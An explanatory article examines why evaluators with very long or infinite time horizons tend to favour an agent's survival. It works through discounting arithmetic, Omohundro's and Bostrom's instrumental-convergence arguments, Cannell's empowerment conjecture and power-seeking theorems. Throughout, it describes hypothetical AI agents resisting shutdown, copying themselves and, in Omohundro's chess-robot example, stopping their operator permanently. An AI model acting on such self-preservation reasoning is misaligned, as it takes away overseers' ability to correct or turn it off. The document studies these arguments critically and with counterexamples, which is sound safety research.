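# Why extending an evaluator's time horizon to infinity tends to produce a survival drive

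## Evaluators, time horizons and a simple choice between ending and continuing

An evaluator is any rule that scores possible futures and so ranks the choices open to an agent. Utility functions and sums of rewards are both examples. An evaluator's time horizon is how far into the future it counts what happens. A yearly bonus has a horizon of twelve months, while a pension fund's accounts may run to seventy years. As the horizon stretches towards infinity, otherwise different evaluators tend to favour policies that keep the agent, or whatever it values, in existence. A survival drive is an agent's tendency to avoid being ended, whether or not it values survival for its own sake.

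Much of the discussion concerns artificial agents. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguished final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. If a final goal "extends some way into the future", the agent can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom's wider thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a reference entry on the idea, limits the claim to most goals by default.

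"Drive" is a slightly unfortunate word for this. It comes from Stephen Omohundro's earlier papers on the "basic drives" of AI systems, and Bostrom complained that it suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, although filing one helps people with all sorts of aims.

### Steps, rewards and discounting

Exact statements about horizons usually concern a Markov decision process, a model with states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state. What comes next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Some processes contain an end state, which the agent can't leave and which modellers use to represent shutdown, death or ruin. The hazard rate is the chance per step that something ends the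 agent regardless of what it does.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on training agents by reward, sorts tasks by their time horizon. A task may last a fixed number of steps, stop when the agent reaches a terminal state, or continue indefinitely. For an indefinite task, the designer either discounts later rewards or uses the average reward per step. Discounting multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99% of its full value, a reward 100 steps away for about 37%, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%.

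The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so a steady 1 unit per step forever is worth 1/(1−γ) units now. This number serves as an effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, the endless discounted stream is worth as much as 100 undiscounted steps. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, link the same expression to the number of steps that effectively count.

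Steps beyond the effective horizon still carry weight, though. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry only about 63% of the total. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight. Under that definition, covering 99% of the weight at γ = 0.99 takes 459 steps.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* argues that discounting only appears to remove the need for a cut-off. The discount factor still contains a horizon, and for every such horizon some task needs a longer one. This is one reason for wanting to extend the horizon to infinity.

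The agent's own planning horizon may also differ from the evaluator's, so an evaluator with a long horizon does not guarantee an agent that plans far ahead. *POMRL* (2022) studies agents that plan with imperfect models of their world. It found that agents with little data did best by planning with a shorter effective horizon, and that the best horizon lengthened as data accumulated.

### One hundred units once, or one unit per step

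Suppose an agent faces a single decision. It can take 100 units of whatever it values and then enter the end state, which scores zero from then on. Or it can decline and receive 1 unit per step, starting now, for as long as it continues. If it declines, it can't accept the offer later. Nothing outside the agent threatens it, and the evaluator counts only the units, with no added value for survival itself.

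Without discounting, continuing is worth T units over a horizon of T steps, and ending is worth 100. The agent therefore ends when the horizon is 50 steps, is indifferent at 100, and continues at 101. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ, continuing is worth 1/(1−γ), which exceeds the 100 units from ending once γ is above 0.99.

| Discount factor γ | Continuing for ever | Taking 100 and ending | Better choice |
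|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | End |
| 0.98 | 50 | 100 | End |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 0.995 | 200 | 100 | Continue |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100 | Continue |

An evaluator can have both a discount factor and a finite horizon, in which case the agent continues only if both are large enough. At γ = 0.995, the horizon must be at least 139 steps. At γ = 0.99 or below, no finite horizon is long enough, because even the endless stream is worth at most 100.

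The agent places no value on its own existence in any row of the table. Its survival drive is a by-product of seeking units, so if continuing earned no units, the same agent would take the 100 units at every horizon.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one way an agent can also come to treat staying on as an end in itself, even when the human's final goal is for it to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful for that goal, and an agent that confuses what is useful with what is rewarding gets a small reward for each step. It may then have an incentive never to finish, because here too the small repeated rewards add up to more than the single reward for shutting down.

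The numbers 100 and 1 are arbitrary. If ending yields a lump of L units and continuing yields r units per step, continuing is better without discounting once the horizon exceeds L/r steps, and with an infinite horizon once γ exceeds 1 − r/L. For a lump of a million units against 1 per step, that means more than a million steps, or a γ above 0.999999. A large enough lump makes ending the better choice at any fixed horizon, but once the lump is fixed, a long enough horizon makes continuing better. The argument for a survival drive depends heavily on fixing the lump first and then letting the horizon grow.

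Dewanto and Gallagher set out a formula, which goes back to David Blackwell's work of 1962, that gives the general reason. Take any policy that depends only on the present state, in a process with finitely many states and actions. Its discounted value is

g/(1−γ) + b + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

Here g is the policy's average reward per step in the limit of infinitely many steps, and b, known as the bias, is a fixed amount that accounts for one-off gains and losses. Continuing has g = 1 and b = 0, while ending has g = 0 and b = 100. As γ rises towards 1, the horizon lengthens and the factor that multiplies g grows without bound, while b stays fixed. The policy with the higher average therefore eventually has the higher value, however large the other policy's finite one-off gain.

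By the same arithmetic, the agent will give up a one-off gain of at most 1/(1−γ) in order to continue, so a more patient agent will give up more. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved a related result for artificial agents with a shutdown button: the more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice to influence whether the button gets pressed. This applies whether the agent prefers the button pressed or unpressed.

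In the 100-or-1 model, the agent's choice changes exactly once as γ rises, but in other environments it can change more than once. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents two small environments in which the agent picks a left or a right branch. In one, the better branch switches from left to right at γ = 0.5. In the other, the left branch is better when γ is very small or very large, and the right branch is better in between. Making an agent somewhat more patient can therefore move it away from the choice it would make in the limit, so a result about infinite horizons may not hold at a horizon of, say, ten thousand steps.

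It also matters that the offer lapses. If it stayed open, an undiscounted agent with a horizon of T steps would collect 1 unit per step until the last step, then take the 100 and end itself. Lengthening the horizon would only postpone that ending. With discounting and no last step, an open offer leaves the threshold unchanged. Waiting one more step and then accepting is worth 1 + 100γ, which is more than 100 when γ exceeds 0.99. Since the agent faces the same comparison at every later step, it never takes the offer.

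### Four ways to score an endless future

Without discounting, an endless stream of 1s and an endless stream of 2s both add up to infinity, so an evaluator cannot rank them by their totals. There are four common ways around this.

| Way of scoring | Definition | Continuing against ending |
|---|---|---|
| Finite totals with the horizon lengthened | Add up the rewards over T steps and see which choice stays best as T grows | T against 100; continuing wins from T = 101 |
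| Discounted totals as γ approaches 1 | Add up the discounted rewards and see which choice stays best as γ nears 1 | 1/(1−γ) against 100; continuing wins above γ = 0.99 |
| Long-run average | Take the reward per step in the limit of infinitely many steps | 1 against 0 |
| Overtaking | One stream beats another if its running total stays ahead from some time on | Continuing is ahead from step 101 on |

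Some rules for comparing endless futures come from economics, where the steps are generations and the rewards are their welfare. In 1928 Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount the welfare of later generations, and economists who agreed with him needed another way to compare endless futures. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) credits the overtaking rule to von Weizsäcker in 1965, and proposes ranking such futures by their discounted totals as the discount factor γ tends to 1. In the theory of decision processes, a policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell optimal. Dewanto and Gallagher note that every finite process has at least one such policy. In the 100-or-1 model it is the policy of continuing, which is best for every γ of 0.99 or more.

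All four rank continuing above ending here, but they differ in what they count. The long-run average is by far the least sensitive. As Jonsson (2017) observes in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems*, improvements in any finite number of periods don't change it, so an agent that maximised the average would turn down a billion units as readily as 100. Overtaking counts every unit, but it leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

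The open offer shows how two of the methods can give different results. For each finite horizon, the best plan is to take the 100 at the last step. Yet continuing forever overtakes every plan that ends on a set date. An agent that takes the offer at step N ends with N + 99 units, and an agent that continues passes that total at step N + 100.

### What the result depends on

A longer horizon favors continuing only if continuing is worth more per step than ending. The model meets this condition by scoring the end state at zero, which is a convention. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a zero-reward end state as the common way to fit tasks that stop into an infinite-horizon framework. If the end state is instead worth 0.9 units per step, the undiscounted agent needs a horizon of more than 990 steps before it continues, and at 1 unit or more no horizon is long enough. If the stream is negative, a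 longer horizon makes ending more attractive. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, draws the same conclusion from Thornley's theorems, that agents that expect to do better if shut down will try to bring their shutdown about.

The agent must also be able to stay alive indefinitely. The model sets the hazard rate at zero. A constant hazard would shrink the value of the reward stream just as discounting does. If every policy eventually reaches a zero-reward end state, the long-run average reward is zero for all of them, regardless of how long the agent survives.

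Comparing a steady reward of 1 per step with a single one-time reward is about as easy as comparisons over an infinite horizon get. The argument works only if the totals are well defined. The overtaking criterion, which prefers the option whose running total eventually stays ahead, can't rank two options whose running totals keep trading the lead.

The case for continuing also depends on whether the stream needs the agent. Bostrom reasons that an agent that is still around can act to make its goal more likely. If a successor, a copy or an institution would deliver the same 1 unit per step anyway, the agent can take the 100 and end without losing anything. A final act can also produce a stream of its own. If the agent puts its 100 units into an endowment that yields 2 units per step for ever, a longer horizon favours ending.

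Thorstad questions the informal argument's inference that agents are likely to avoid shutdown because self-preservation would help with a wide range of final goals. An agent may have several final goals at once, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, could conflict with staying on. Whether self-preservation helps the whole set depends on what the goals are and how much each weighs. In the 100-or-1 model, the +1 per step is already the net value after that weighing. Suppose the evaluator also subtracts 2 units for every step on which the agent stays on against its operators' wishes, and the operators want it off. Each step is then worth −1, so the agent takes the 100 and ends at every horizon.

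## The case that long horizons make different goals converge on persistence

The steady stream in the 100-or-1 model is an assumption. People who expect survival drives in general argue more broadly that almost any goal supplies a stream like this, because such a goal leaves an agent with something useful to do tomorrow. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued this for agents that look some distance ahead. A few other writers, mostly on blogs and in comment threads, extended the horizon to its limit and asked what the most far-sighted agents would have in common.

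### The chess robot and the off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) chose a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless. He argued that without special precautions, the robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Suppose a robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so that future scores very low. A robot that chooses actions by expected utility will therefore try to prevent anyone from unplugging it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarked that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this argument and explain it to friends, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up and angrily disputed it.

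Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extended the example to a robot that expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it. The robot acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, since a utility function that counts only chess gives no negative weight to murder. The same reasoning supports making backups, dispersing copies of data and defending against intruders. By "drive", Omohundro meant a default tendency that the system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts it.

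Omohundro did not state a time horizon, but the phrase "as many games as possible" implies an unlimited one, since it describes an undiscounted total with no last game. If the robot's goal were only to win its current chess game, the same argument would give it a reason to stay switched on until the game ended, but not afterwards.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) was more explicit about time when he discussed self-improvement. He said that a system with more efficient algorithms will have "better performance forever". This reverses the 100-or-1 choice, because the agent takes a one-time loss now in exchange for a stream of gains later. The improvement is therefore worth making only if the horizon is long enough.

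Omohundro also gave a reason to expect advanced systems to maximise expected utility. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using time and energy without improving its position, and competitors can exploit it. Market competition and natural selection penalise only the irrationalities that someone is exploiting, but a self-improving system would look for all of its own. According to the expected utility theorem, the limit of that process is an agent that acts as if it were maximising some utility function.

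The theorem constrains how an agent weighs outcomes against one another, but not which outcomes it cares about. An agent that cares only about the next five minutes can satisfy it perfectly. Pressure towards rationality therefore does not by itself lengthen an agent's horizon, and a long horizon has to come from the agent's goal.

### How far ahead Bostrom's agent looks

Bostrom limited his argument to agents whose final goals concern the future. He concluded only that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, such agents would care about their own survival to some degree. He did not specify a minimum horizon or extend the horizon to infinity.

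An agent that discounts the future can keep investing in it indefinitely, as Bostrom argued in a footnote about space probes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose launching a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 3 units 100 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the return is worth about 1.1 units at the time of launch, so the launch is worthwhile. If the launch is a million steps away, its return is worth almost nothing today, but discounting shrinks the resources it uses by the same factor, so it is still worthwhile. At γ = 0.98, the return is worth only about 0.4 units at launch, so no launch is ever worthwhile.

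Whether a sacrifice is worthwhile depends on the delay between the sacrifice and its benefit, regardless of how far both are from the present. So if survival is worth a certain sacrifice today, it will be worth the same sacrifice at every later date, as long as the agent's circumstances don't change.

Bostrom also argued that an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still have reason to gather resources from far beyond it, because it could use them to build ever stronger defences around the planet. If technology made expansion easy enough, this might continue indefinitely, even if each new layer of defence added very little. The agent's aim in this case is to preserve what it values. Bostrom thought that for software, which can copy itself and switch bodies, keeping its final goals intact would matter more than keeping any particular machine running.

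### Goal system zero

Richard Hollerith, a regular commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias, extended the time horizon to infinity. In 1992 he adopted a set of values that he called "goal system zero", which is indifferent to every effect that doesn't last. His careful definition uses the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl instead of the word "permanent". These models draw an arrow from each cause to its effects. A terminal effect is one that causes nothing else, so no arrows lead out of it. Goal system zero values terminal effects and treats everything else as a means to them.

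Hollerith derived two activities from this. The first is to make the process that carries out the goal more secure and robust, which he thought would probably mean sending machines away from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light and building the capacity for vast computations. The second is to improve that process's model of reality, above all through physics and cosmology. The survival of the process therefore comes first, and Hollerith himself, or any given machine, could drop out without loss if the process went on.

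Another commenter objected that everything is permanent, because in relativity every event has a fixed place in four-dimensional spacetime, so a sneeze is as permanent as a galaxy. Hollerith answered that general relativity still distinguishes time from the other dimensions, which is enough to give "lasting" a meaning. He added that he had mentioned time only for brevity and could restate everything in terms of causes.

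The reply meets the objection, since a sneeze has further effects and so isn't terminal. But the causal definition creates another problem, because something can last for ever and still have effects. A monument that stood for ever would keep reflecting light, so it would never stop being a cause. If every event has some further effect, an endless universe contains no terminal effects, and goal system zero ranks all actions equally.

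There is a similar gap if the universe is finite. Hollerith considered what he would want if someone proved that he could have no permanent effect and that everything would eventually end. He withdrew an earlier statement that he would then have no preferences, but admitted that he had not thought seriously about what his preferences would be. The long-run average also gives no way to choose between futures if they all eventually end in nothing.

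Goal system zero also differs from Omohundro's claim in that it is a single goal, far-sighted by definition, which one person adopted outright. It illustrates what an evaluator might favour if only lasting things counted, but it gives no reason to think that agents with other goals, such as playing chess or making paperclips, would favour the same things.

### Should a useful means become an end?

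In 2008, a blogger known as Roko proposed "Universal Instrumental Values", the things that a large majority of agents would pursue as means, whatever their final goals. He suggested that people should adopt these means as their own final goals. He considered values chosen this way more objective than philosophers' lists of good things, such as life, consciousness, health and strength.

An early commenter called Carl objected that agents can all have a use for power without agreeing on who should hold it. He imagined one agent that wants as much suffering as possible and another that wants as much pleasure as possible. Each wants power for agents like itself, and might prefer a world in which everyone has less power if that hurts the other side more. Roko replied that he had meant each agent in isolation. That is a large concession if the values are supposed to be shared, since two agents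 can both have a drive to survive and each want the other gone because of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote much of Overcoming Bias at the time, began a long reply by disputing the word "universal". He argued that for any action, there is a possible mind whose utility function forbids it. Given some way of weighting possible minds, one could still find actions that a large majority would choose, such as pressing a button that supplies free energy.

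Yudkowsky's main objection was that a means loses its point when it is cut off from its end. Driving a car is useful for buying chocolate and for getting to dinner parties, and practically every intelligent agent finds it useful to travel. Roko's rule would therefore make travel a final goal, and its followers would drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had missed this because he thought only of means that people find appealing, such as creativity. The chocolate example comes from an earlier essay, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, in which a shopper is about to drive to the supermarket but hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all its chocolate. The shopper then has no reason to make the drive or to have the car keys.

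Yudkowsky also rejected the claim to objectivity. Once somebody has fixed a weighting over possible agents, there is an objective answer to how many of them pursue a given means. But it doesn't follow that an agent should value that means for its own sake, and most agents wouldn't draw that conclusion. A paperclip maximiser could agree that nearly every agent finds travel useful without changing its goal of making paperclips.

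Roko conceded most of this in the comments. He wrote that finding universality attractive is itself a preference that one can reject, and that he now considered objective morality a nonsense concept. He still thought his proposal usefully stated a theme in transhumanist thought that he called "techno-worship", but he would not want anyone to build an untested philosophical idea like this into a powerful AI.

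The concession does not change the prediction. Agents with different goals may still have a use for staying in existence, just as people with different destinations still have a use for a car. But Yudkowsky's point limits the kind of survival drive that a long horizon can produce. If survival is a means, the drive should disappear once survival stops serving the goal. An agent that kept trying to survive anyway would have needed some further change, such as the confusion of means with ends described earlier, or a process that selects for persistence.

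### One attractor under several names

Tim Tyler, a commentator on machine intelligence, noticed that Roko's values, Omohundro's drives and goal system zero seemed to be the same idea, apart from the promotion of means to ends. He described this idea as an attractor, in which agents that are serious about their long-term goals first take control of large amounts of space and resources to avoid low-utility fates such as being eaten by aliens.

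Tyler also said that a designer can avoid the behaviour by making the agent discount the future or by adding constraints to its goal, though either makes the agent less likely to achieve its long-term goal. One simple constraint would be a clause in the utility function that has the agent turn itself off in 2100.

Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence* describes two problems with such a date. If the agent values nothing that happens after 2100, it can improve its score by pushing its problems past that date, for instance by leaving its waste for others. If it cares about what happens afterward, it has reason to build helpers or hire subcontractors to carry on its work, which defeats the purpose of switching it off. Tyler suggests that the designer could reduce the second problem by first putting the agent into a quiet state, in which its score depends on not doing its former work and on calling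 off its helpers.

Jacob Cannell, who later gave the idea its most explicit form, joined the same discussion. He had reached a similar conclusion by thinking about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its world. He expected that with a long enough horizon, which he specified as infinite, the agent's behaviour would converge on maximising its computing power and using it to simulate and predict the universe. Another commenter observed that this still sounded like a means to some other goal.

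These writers agree less closely than Tyler suggested. Hollerith expected spacecraft and physics, Tyler expected control of resources, and Cannell expected computation. But each of these requires that the agent, or something carrying out its goal, still exists. The writers were also reading and answering one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that the idea is right.

### Cannell's empowerment limit

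Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argued that if nearly every long-term goal calls for the same preparations, an AI that wants to help people need not learn the details of what they value. It can instead increase their power to pursue their goals, whatever those are. The argument depends on power being a good stand-in for value, which Cannell tried to express in a formula.

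He started from a measure called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its own later observations. Many later researchers substitute the later state of the world, because an agent can raise its score on the original measure simply by standing in front of a mirror. In symbols, for a sequence of actions A and a resulting state S,

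empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A,

where I(A; S) is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the resulting state. If actions have certain outcomes, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight different states in three moves has 3 bits of empowerment over those moves. An agent whose every action leads to the same place has none.

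Empowerment's connection with survival follows from its definition. Once the agent reaches the end state, nothing it does makes any difference, so its empowerment stays at zero. Cannell noted that an agent about to die has almost no empowerment.

The next ingredient is an ordinary discounted sum. Let w(t) be the state of the world at step t, and V(w(t)) the value that some goal assigns to it. The goal scores a whole future as

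V(w(0)) + γV(w(1)) + γ²V(w(2)) + …

Cannell then replaced V with a power function P, which scores each state by how much the agent can do from there. He claimed that, for a wide class of goals, planning with P and planning with V give approximately the same plan as γ approaches 1:

plan for the discounted sum of P ≈ plan for the discounted sum of V.

If this is right, all those goals lead to a survival drive. The planner that maximises power avoids the end state because power there is zero, and every other planner in the class behaves nearly the same way. Cannell called the shared plan a "convergent golden path".

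The intuition is that when a payoff lies very far off, almost all of the plan is preparation, and preparation looks much the same whatever the goal: learning how the world works, gathering resources and staying alive. Cannell's example is human reproduction, which comes about 32 years after birth, or roughly 100 billion cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms. An infant can't plan that far ahead, so evolution gave people drives for things that are useful along the way, such as status and knowledge.

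He also pointed to experiments by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an artificial assistant in a small grid world tried to increase another agent's options without knowing what that agent wanted. With a long enough planning horizon, the assistant opened a door and then moved aside, which let the other agent reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent inside a tunnel has few options. In this case, a longer horizon did make planning for power agree with planning for the goal.

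A commenter cited a less favorable result from a game about landing a spacecraft on the Moon. Researchers had trained an artificial copilot partly to preserve the human pilot's empowerment. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to hover and override the pilot, since a craft on the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell replied that the game was too short. If the craft had limited fuel and the crew had years of work to do on the surface, landing safely would also be the empowering choice. That may well be right, but the grid world is also small and simple, so it can't show what happens near the limit either.

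### Exceptions and missing steps

Cannell granted several exceptions, and the "almost" in his title refers to one of them. Someone who spends $100 on a good meal gives up a little long-term power for a short-term pleasure, but a planner that counted only empowerment would always keep the money. He therefore offered empowerment as a substitute only for the long-term part of what people value, beyond some cut-off. The infinite limit itself raises a further problem, which is whether such a planner would ever spend anything. Cannell also treated sexual attraction and reproduction as the main human departures from empowerment, and noted that P and V must keep track of the same agent as it changes.

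Cannell acknowledged that his limit does not hold for agents that want to stop existing, which is the most important exception here. A commenter asked what an AI devoted to her empowerment would do if, after 500 years of mountains, theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, she decided that she had had enough. Cannell agreed that an AI with that sole aim would never want her to give up. He defended this outcome by arguing that a wish to die comes from suffering, which a sufficiently capable helper could remove. Whether or not that defence succeeds, his claim already excludes goals that ceasing to exist would serve, and these are the clearest counterexamples to a general survival drive.

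The claim is a conjecture. Cannell referred to "convergence to empowerment theorems" but supplied no proof, and several pieces are missing, including a definition of "approximately the same plan". A natural definition would be that an agent following the power plan loses a vanishing share of the value it could have had. Cannell also wrote the limit only on the power side of his formula, which leaves γ unspecified on the goal side. If the limit applies to both sides, both sums can grow without bound, and the proof needs one of the ways of comparing endless futures set out earlier.

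The most serious gap in the argument is that it sets no condition on goals and worlds. Without one, the claim is false. Suppose an agent must choose once between a locked workshop and a hall with two rooms. In the workshop it makes 1 unit per step for ever and has nothing to decide. In the hall it can move freely between the rooms for ever, but it makes nothing. With discount factor γ, the workshop is worth 1/(1−γ) units more to a planner that maximises units, while the hall is worth 1/(1−γ) bits more to a planner that maximises empowerment, measured one step ahead. Both differences grow as γ approaches 1, so the two planners never agree.

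The claim still fails if the workshop is unlocked. If the agent can move freely among all three rooms, it has the same empowerment in each, about 1.6 bits, so a planner that counts only power is indifferent between the rooms and may never make a unit. A proof would have to assume that the agent can turn power into what it values and eventually does.

Cannell's remark that empowerment lies close to the median of all self-centred utility functions doesn't show that different goals lead to the same plan. A plan can be near the middle of a large set of goals and still serve many of them badly. To show that the plans coincide, one would have to bound the loss for each goal in the class, not just the average loss.

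A survival drive requires much less than Cannell's formula. If we add an end state that scores zero to either version of the example, both planners avoid it, though they disagree about where to go instead. The planner that counts units avoids it because making units is better than making none, regardless of empowerment. A patient enough evaluator will avoid the end state whenever some way of continuing is worth more per step than the end state. Theorems about Markov decision processes can address how many goals meet that condition, and in what kinds of world.

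## What theorems about Markov decision processes show

A general claim about survival drives must specify which goals and environments it covers. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) had done this for finite Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, before Cannell made his conjecture. They counted how many reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown in a given environment. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward and can settle somewhere other than shutdown, they proved that at least as many reward functions favour settling elsewhere as favour shutdown. Convergence on avoiding shutdown therefore does occur in these models, but it depends on the layout of the environment and on which goals one counts.

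### Counting goals by shuffling rewards

Turner and colleagues start from a decision process without rewards and treat a goal as a reward function, which gives each state a number. They keep the environment fixed and shuffle the numbers among the states. Each arrangement is a different goal, and they call the full set of arrangements the orbit of the original reward function.

Suppose an agent chooses once among three permanent states: shutdown, a library and a garden. The rewards 0, 1 and 5 can be assigned to these states in six ways. In two of them, shutdown has the reward of 5, so a far-sighted agent shuts down. In the other four, it goes to the library or the garden. Any three different rewards give the same four-to-two split.

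In general, one option beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many arrangements strictly favour it as strictly favour the other. This condition is strong because it must hold whatever numbers one starts with, but an even split is enough to satisfy it.

The proof pairs each goal that favours shutdown over the library with a goal that favours the library over shutdown. If the agent prefers shutdown under some arrangement of rewards, swapping the rewards of those two states gives the library the larger reward, so the agent prefers the library. Swapping again restores the original arrangement, so no two arrangements share a partner. Goals that favour shutdown therefore can't outnumber goals that favour the library.

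### Where a policy settles

The long-run average depends only on how often the agent visits each state once it has settled down. To express this, Turner and colleagues use what textbooks call recurrent state distributions, which are the long-run patterns that a policy can settle into. For a policy that starts in a given state, let f(γ) be the list of its expected discounted visits, with one entry per state, where a visit after t steps counts γᵗ. The entries add up to 1/(1−γ). The long-run pattern is

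d = the limit of (1−γ) f(γ) as γ approaches 1.

Each entry of d is the share of time that the agent spends in one state in the long run, and the shares add up to 1. An agent that stays in the library forever has a share of 1 there, even if it first spends a thousand steps in the garden. An agent that alternates between the two has a share of one half in each. The long-run average reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its share. If the agent can stay in either place, alternating never earns a higher average than staying in the better one, so the theorems need not cover that pattern.

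The main theorem compares two sets of long-run patterns, D and D′, that the agent can reach from the same starting state. Suppose some swap of states turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D, so that D contains a copy of D′. Suppose also that the patterns in D and D′ share no states with the other patterns worth considering. Then, for most reward functions, the best average is at least as likely to come from D as from D′. If D also contains another pattern that is the unique best for some reward function, the claim is false with D and D′ exchanged.

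A corollary covers any state in which the agent can stay forever by looping back to it. If the agent can also reach and stay in at least one other such state, then for most reward functions it tends to end up somewhere other than the first state. If a third such state is available, the reverse claim, that for most reward functions the agent tends to end up in the first state, is false.

The corollary applies equally to shutdown, the library, and the exact centre of a room where a robot could idle. Turner and colleagues point out that such a robot tends not to stay at that spot for ever, though it may well pass through it. Shutdown differs because an agent can't leave it, so an agent that tends not to stay there for ever must tend not to enter. In these models, the survival drive arises because shutdown is inescapable and is one of several states where the agent could stay for ever.

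The video game Pac-Man illustrates this if we keep its dynamics but drop its score. In one position, moving left takes the player into a ghost and a "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns open. Not moving left is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the real score.

### A choice between shutdown and a hub

A slightly larger example shows how much of this comes from the horizon. From the start, the agent can enter either shutdown, which is permanent, or a hub. From the hub, it must move to one of nine other permanent states. Every state's reward, including shutdown's, is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

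Let x be the reward in shutdown, h the reward in the hub and M the highest reward among the nine other permanent states. Counting from the first step after the start, the two choices are worth

shutdown: x + γx + γ²x + … = x/(1−γ)

hub: h + γM + γ²M + … = h + γM/(1−γ).

Multiplying both by 1−γ gives the condition for avoiding shutdown:

(1−γ)h + γM > x.

As γ approaches 0, the condition becomes h > x. Because h and x are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be larger, so the agent avoids shutdown with probability 1/2. As γ approaches 1, the condition becomes M > x, which fails only if shutdown has the highest of the ten permanent rewards. Each of the ten is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent avoids shutdown with probability 9/10.

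Both limits hold for every continuous distribution, but the values between them depend on the distribution's shape. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that x falls below the left-hand side equals the expected value of that side. The hub's reward averages 0.5 and the highest of nine draws averages 0.9, so the chance of avoiding shutdown is 0.5(1−γ) + 0.9γ, or 0.5 + 0.4γ.

| Discount factor γ | Share of goals that avoid shutdown |
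|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 89.6% |
| Approaching 1 | 90% |

The rise from 50% to 90% is a net figure. In about 41% of draws, the agent picks shutdown when it is short-sighted and the hub when it is patient, because h < x < M. In about 1% of draws (1/11 × 1/10, or 1 in 110), it does the opposite, because the hub has the highest reward of all and shutdown the second highest. A short-sighted agent then takes the hub for its one good step, while a patient agent prefers shutdown as the better place to stay. A longer horizon can therefore create a preference for shutdown as well as remove one, though here it removes one far more often.

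The number of alternatives matters as much as the horizon. With k other permanent states instead of nine, the patient agent avoids shutdown in k/(k+1) of the draws, which is 99% for 99 states but only 50% for one. For any finite k, some goals favour shutdown however patient the agent is. The corollary alone guarantees only an even split, and the nine-in-ten figure comes from the symmetry among all ten permanent states.

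### What Blackwell's theorem adds

Turner and colleagues proved their main theorem for the long-run average and left the link to discount factors just below 1 for future work. Blackwell (1962) had already supplied much of that link in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*. He studied the undiscounted case as the limit of discounted ones and proved that every finite process has a Blackwell-optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state.

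This is because the discounted value of a fixed policy is one polynomial in γ divided by another. Two different fractions of this kind can be equal at only finitely many values of γ, so any two policies can switch order only finitely often. Because there are finitely many policies, the last switch happens at some γ below 1, and the same policy remains optimal as γ rises from there towards 1. Turner and colleagues cite Steven Lippman's 1968 result that two patterns of visits can switch order at most 2N + 1 times in a process with N states. The bound allows 25 switches in the twelve-state hub example, but the condition there is linear in γ, so the order switches at most once.

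The long-run average ignores one-off gains, so many policies tie for optimal. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that policies that are optimal for large enough discount factors are also optimal for the average. These policies still take one-off gains into account, so they avoid pointless waiting whenever it would reduce reward.

The other improvement is that an agent doesn't need infinite patience to behave as if it had it. In the hub example, suppose shutdown gives a reward of 0.8 per step, the hub gives 0.3 and the best of the nine gives 0.9. The agent chooses the hub once γ exceeds about 0.83, and raising γ further doesn't change its choice. If the best of the nine gives only 0.801, the threshold rises to about 0.998.

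The threshold depends on the goal, and no threshold below 1 works for all goals. But an orbit contains finitely many arrangements, so if the rewards in the hub example are all different, the orbit has a highest threshold. Above it, the number of arrangements that avoid shutdown is the same as under average reward. In random draws from a continuous distribution, ties have probability zero, so the share that avoids shutdown approaches the share under average reward as γ approaches 1.

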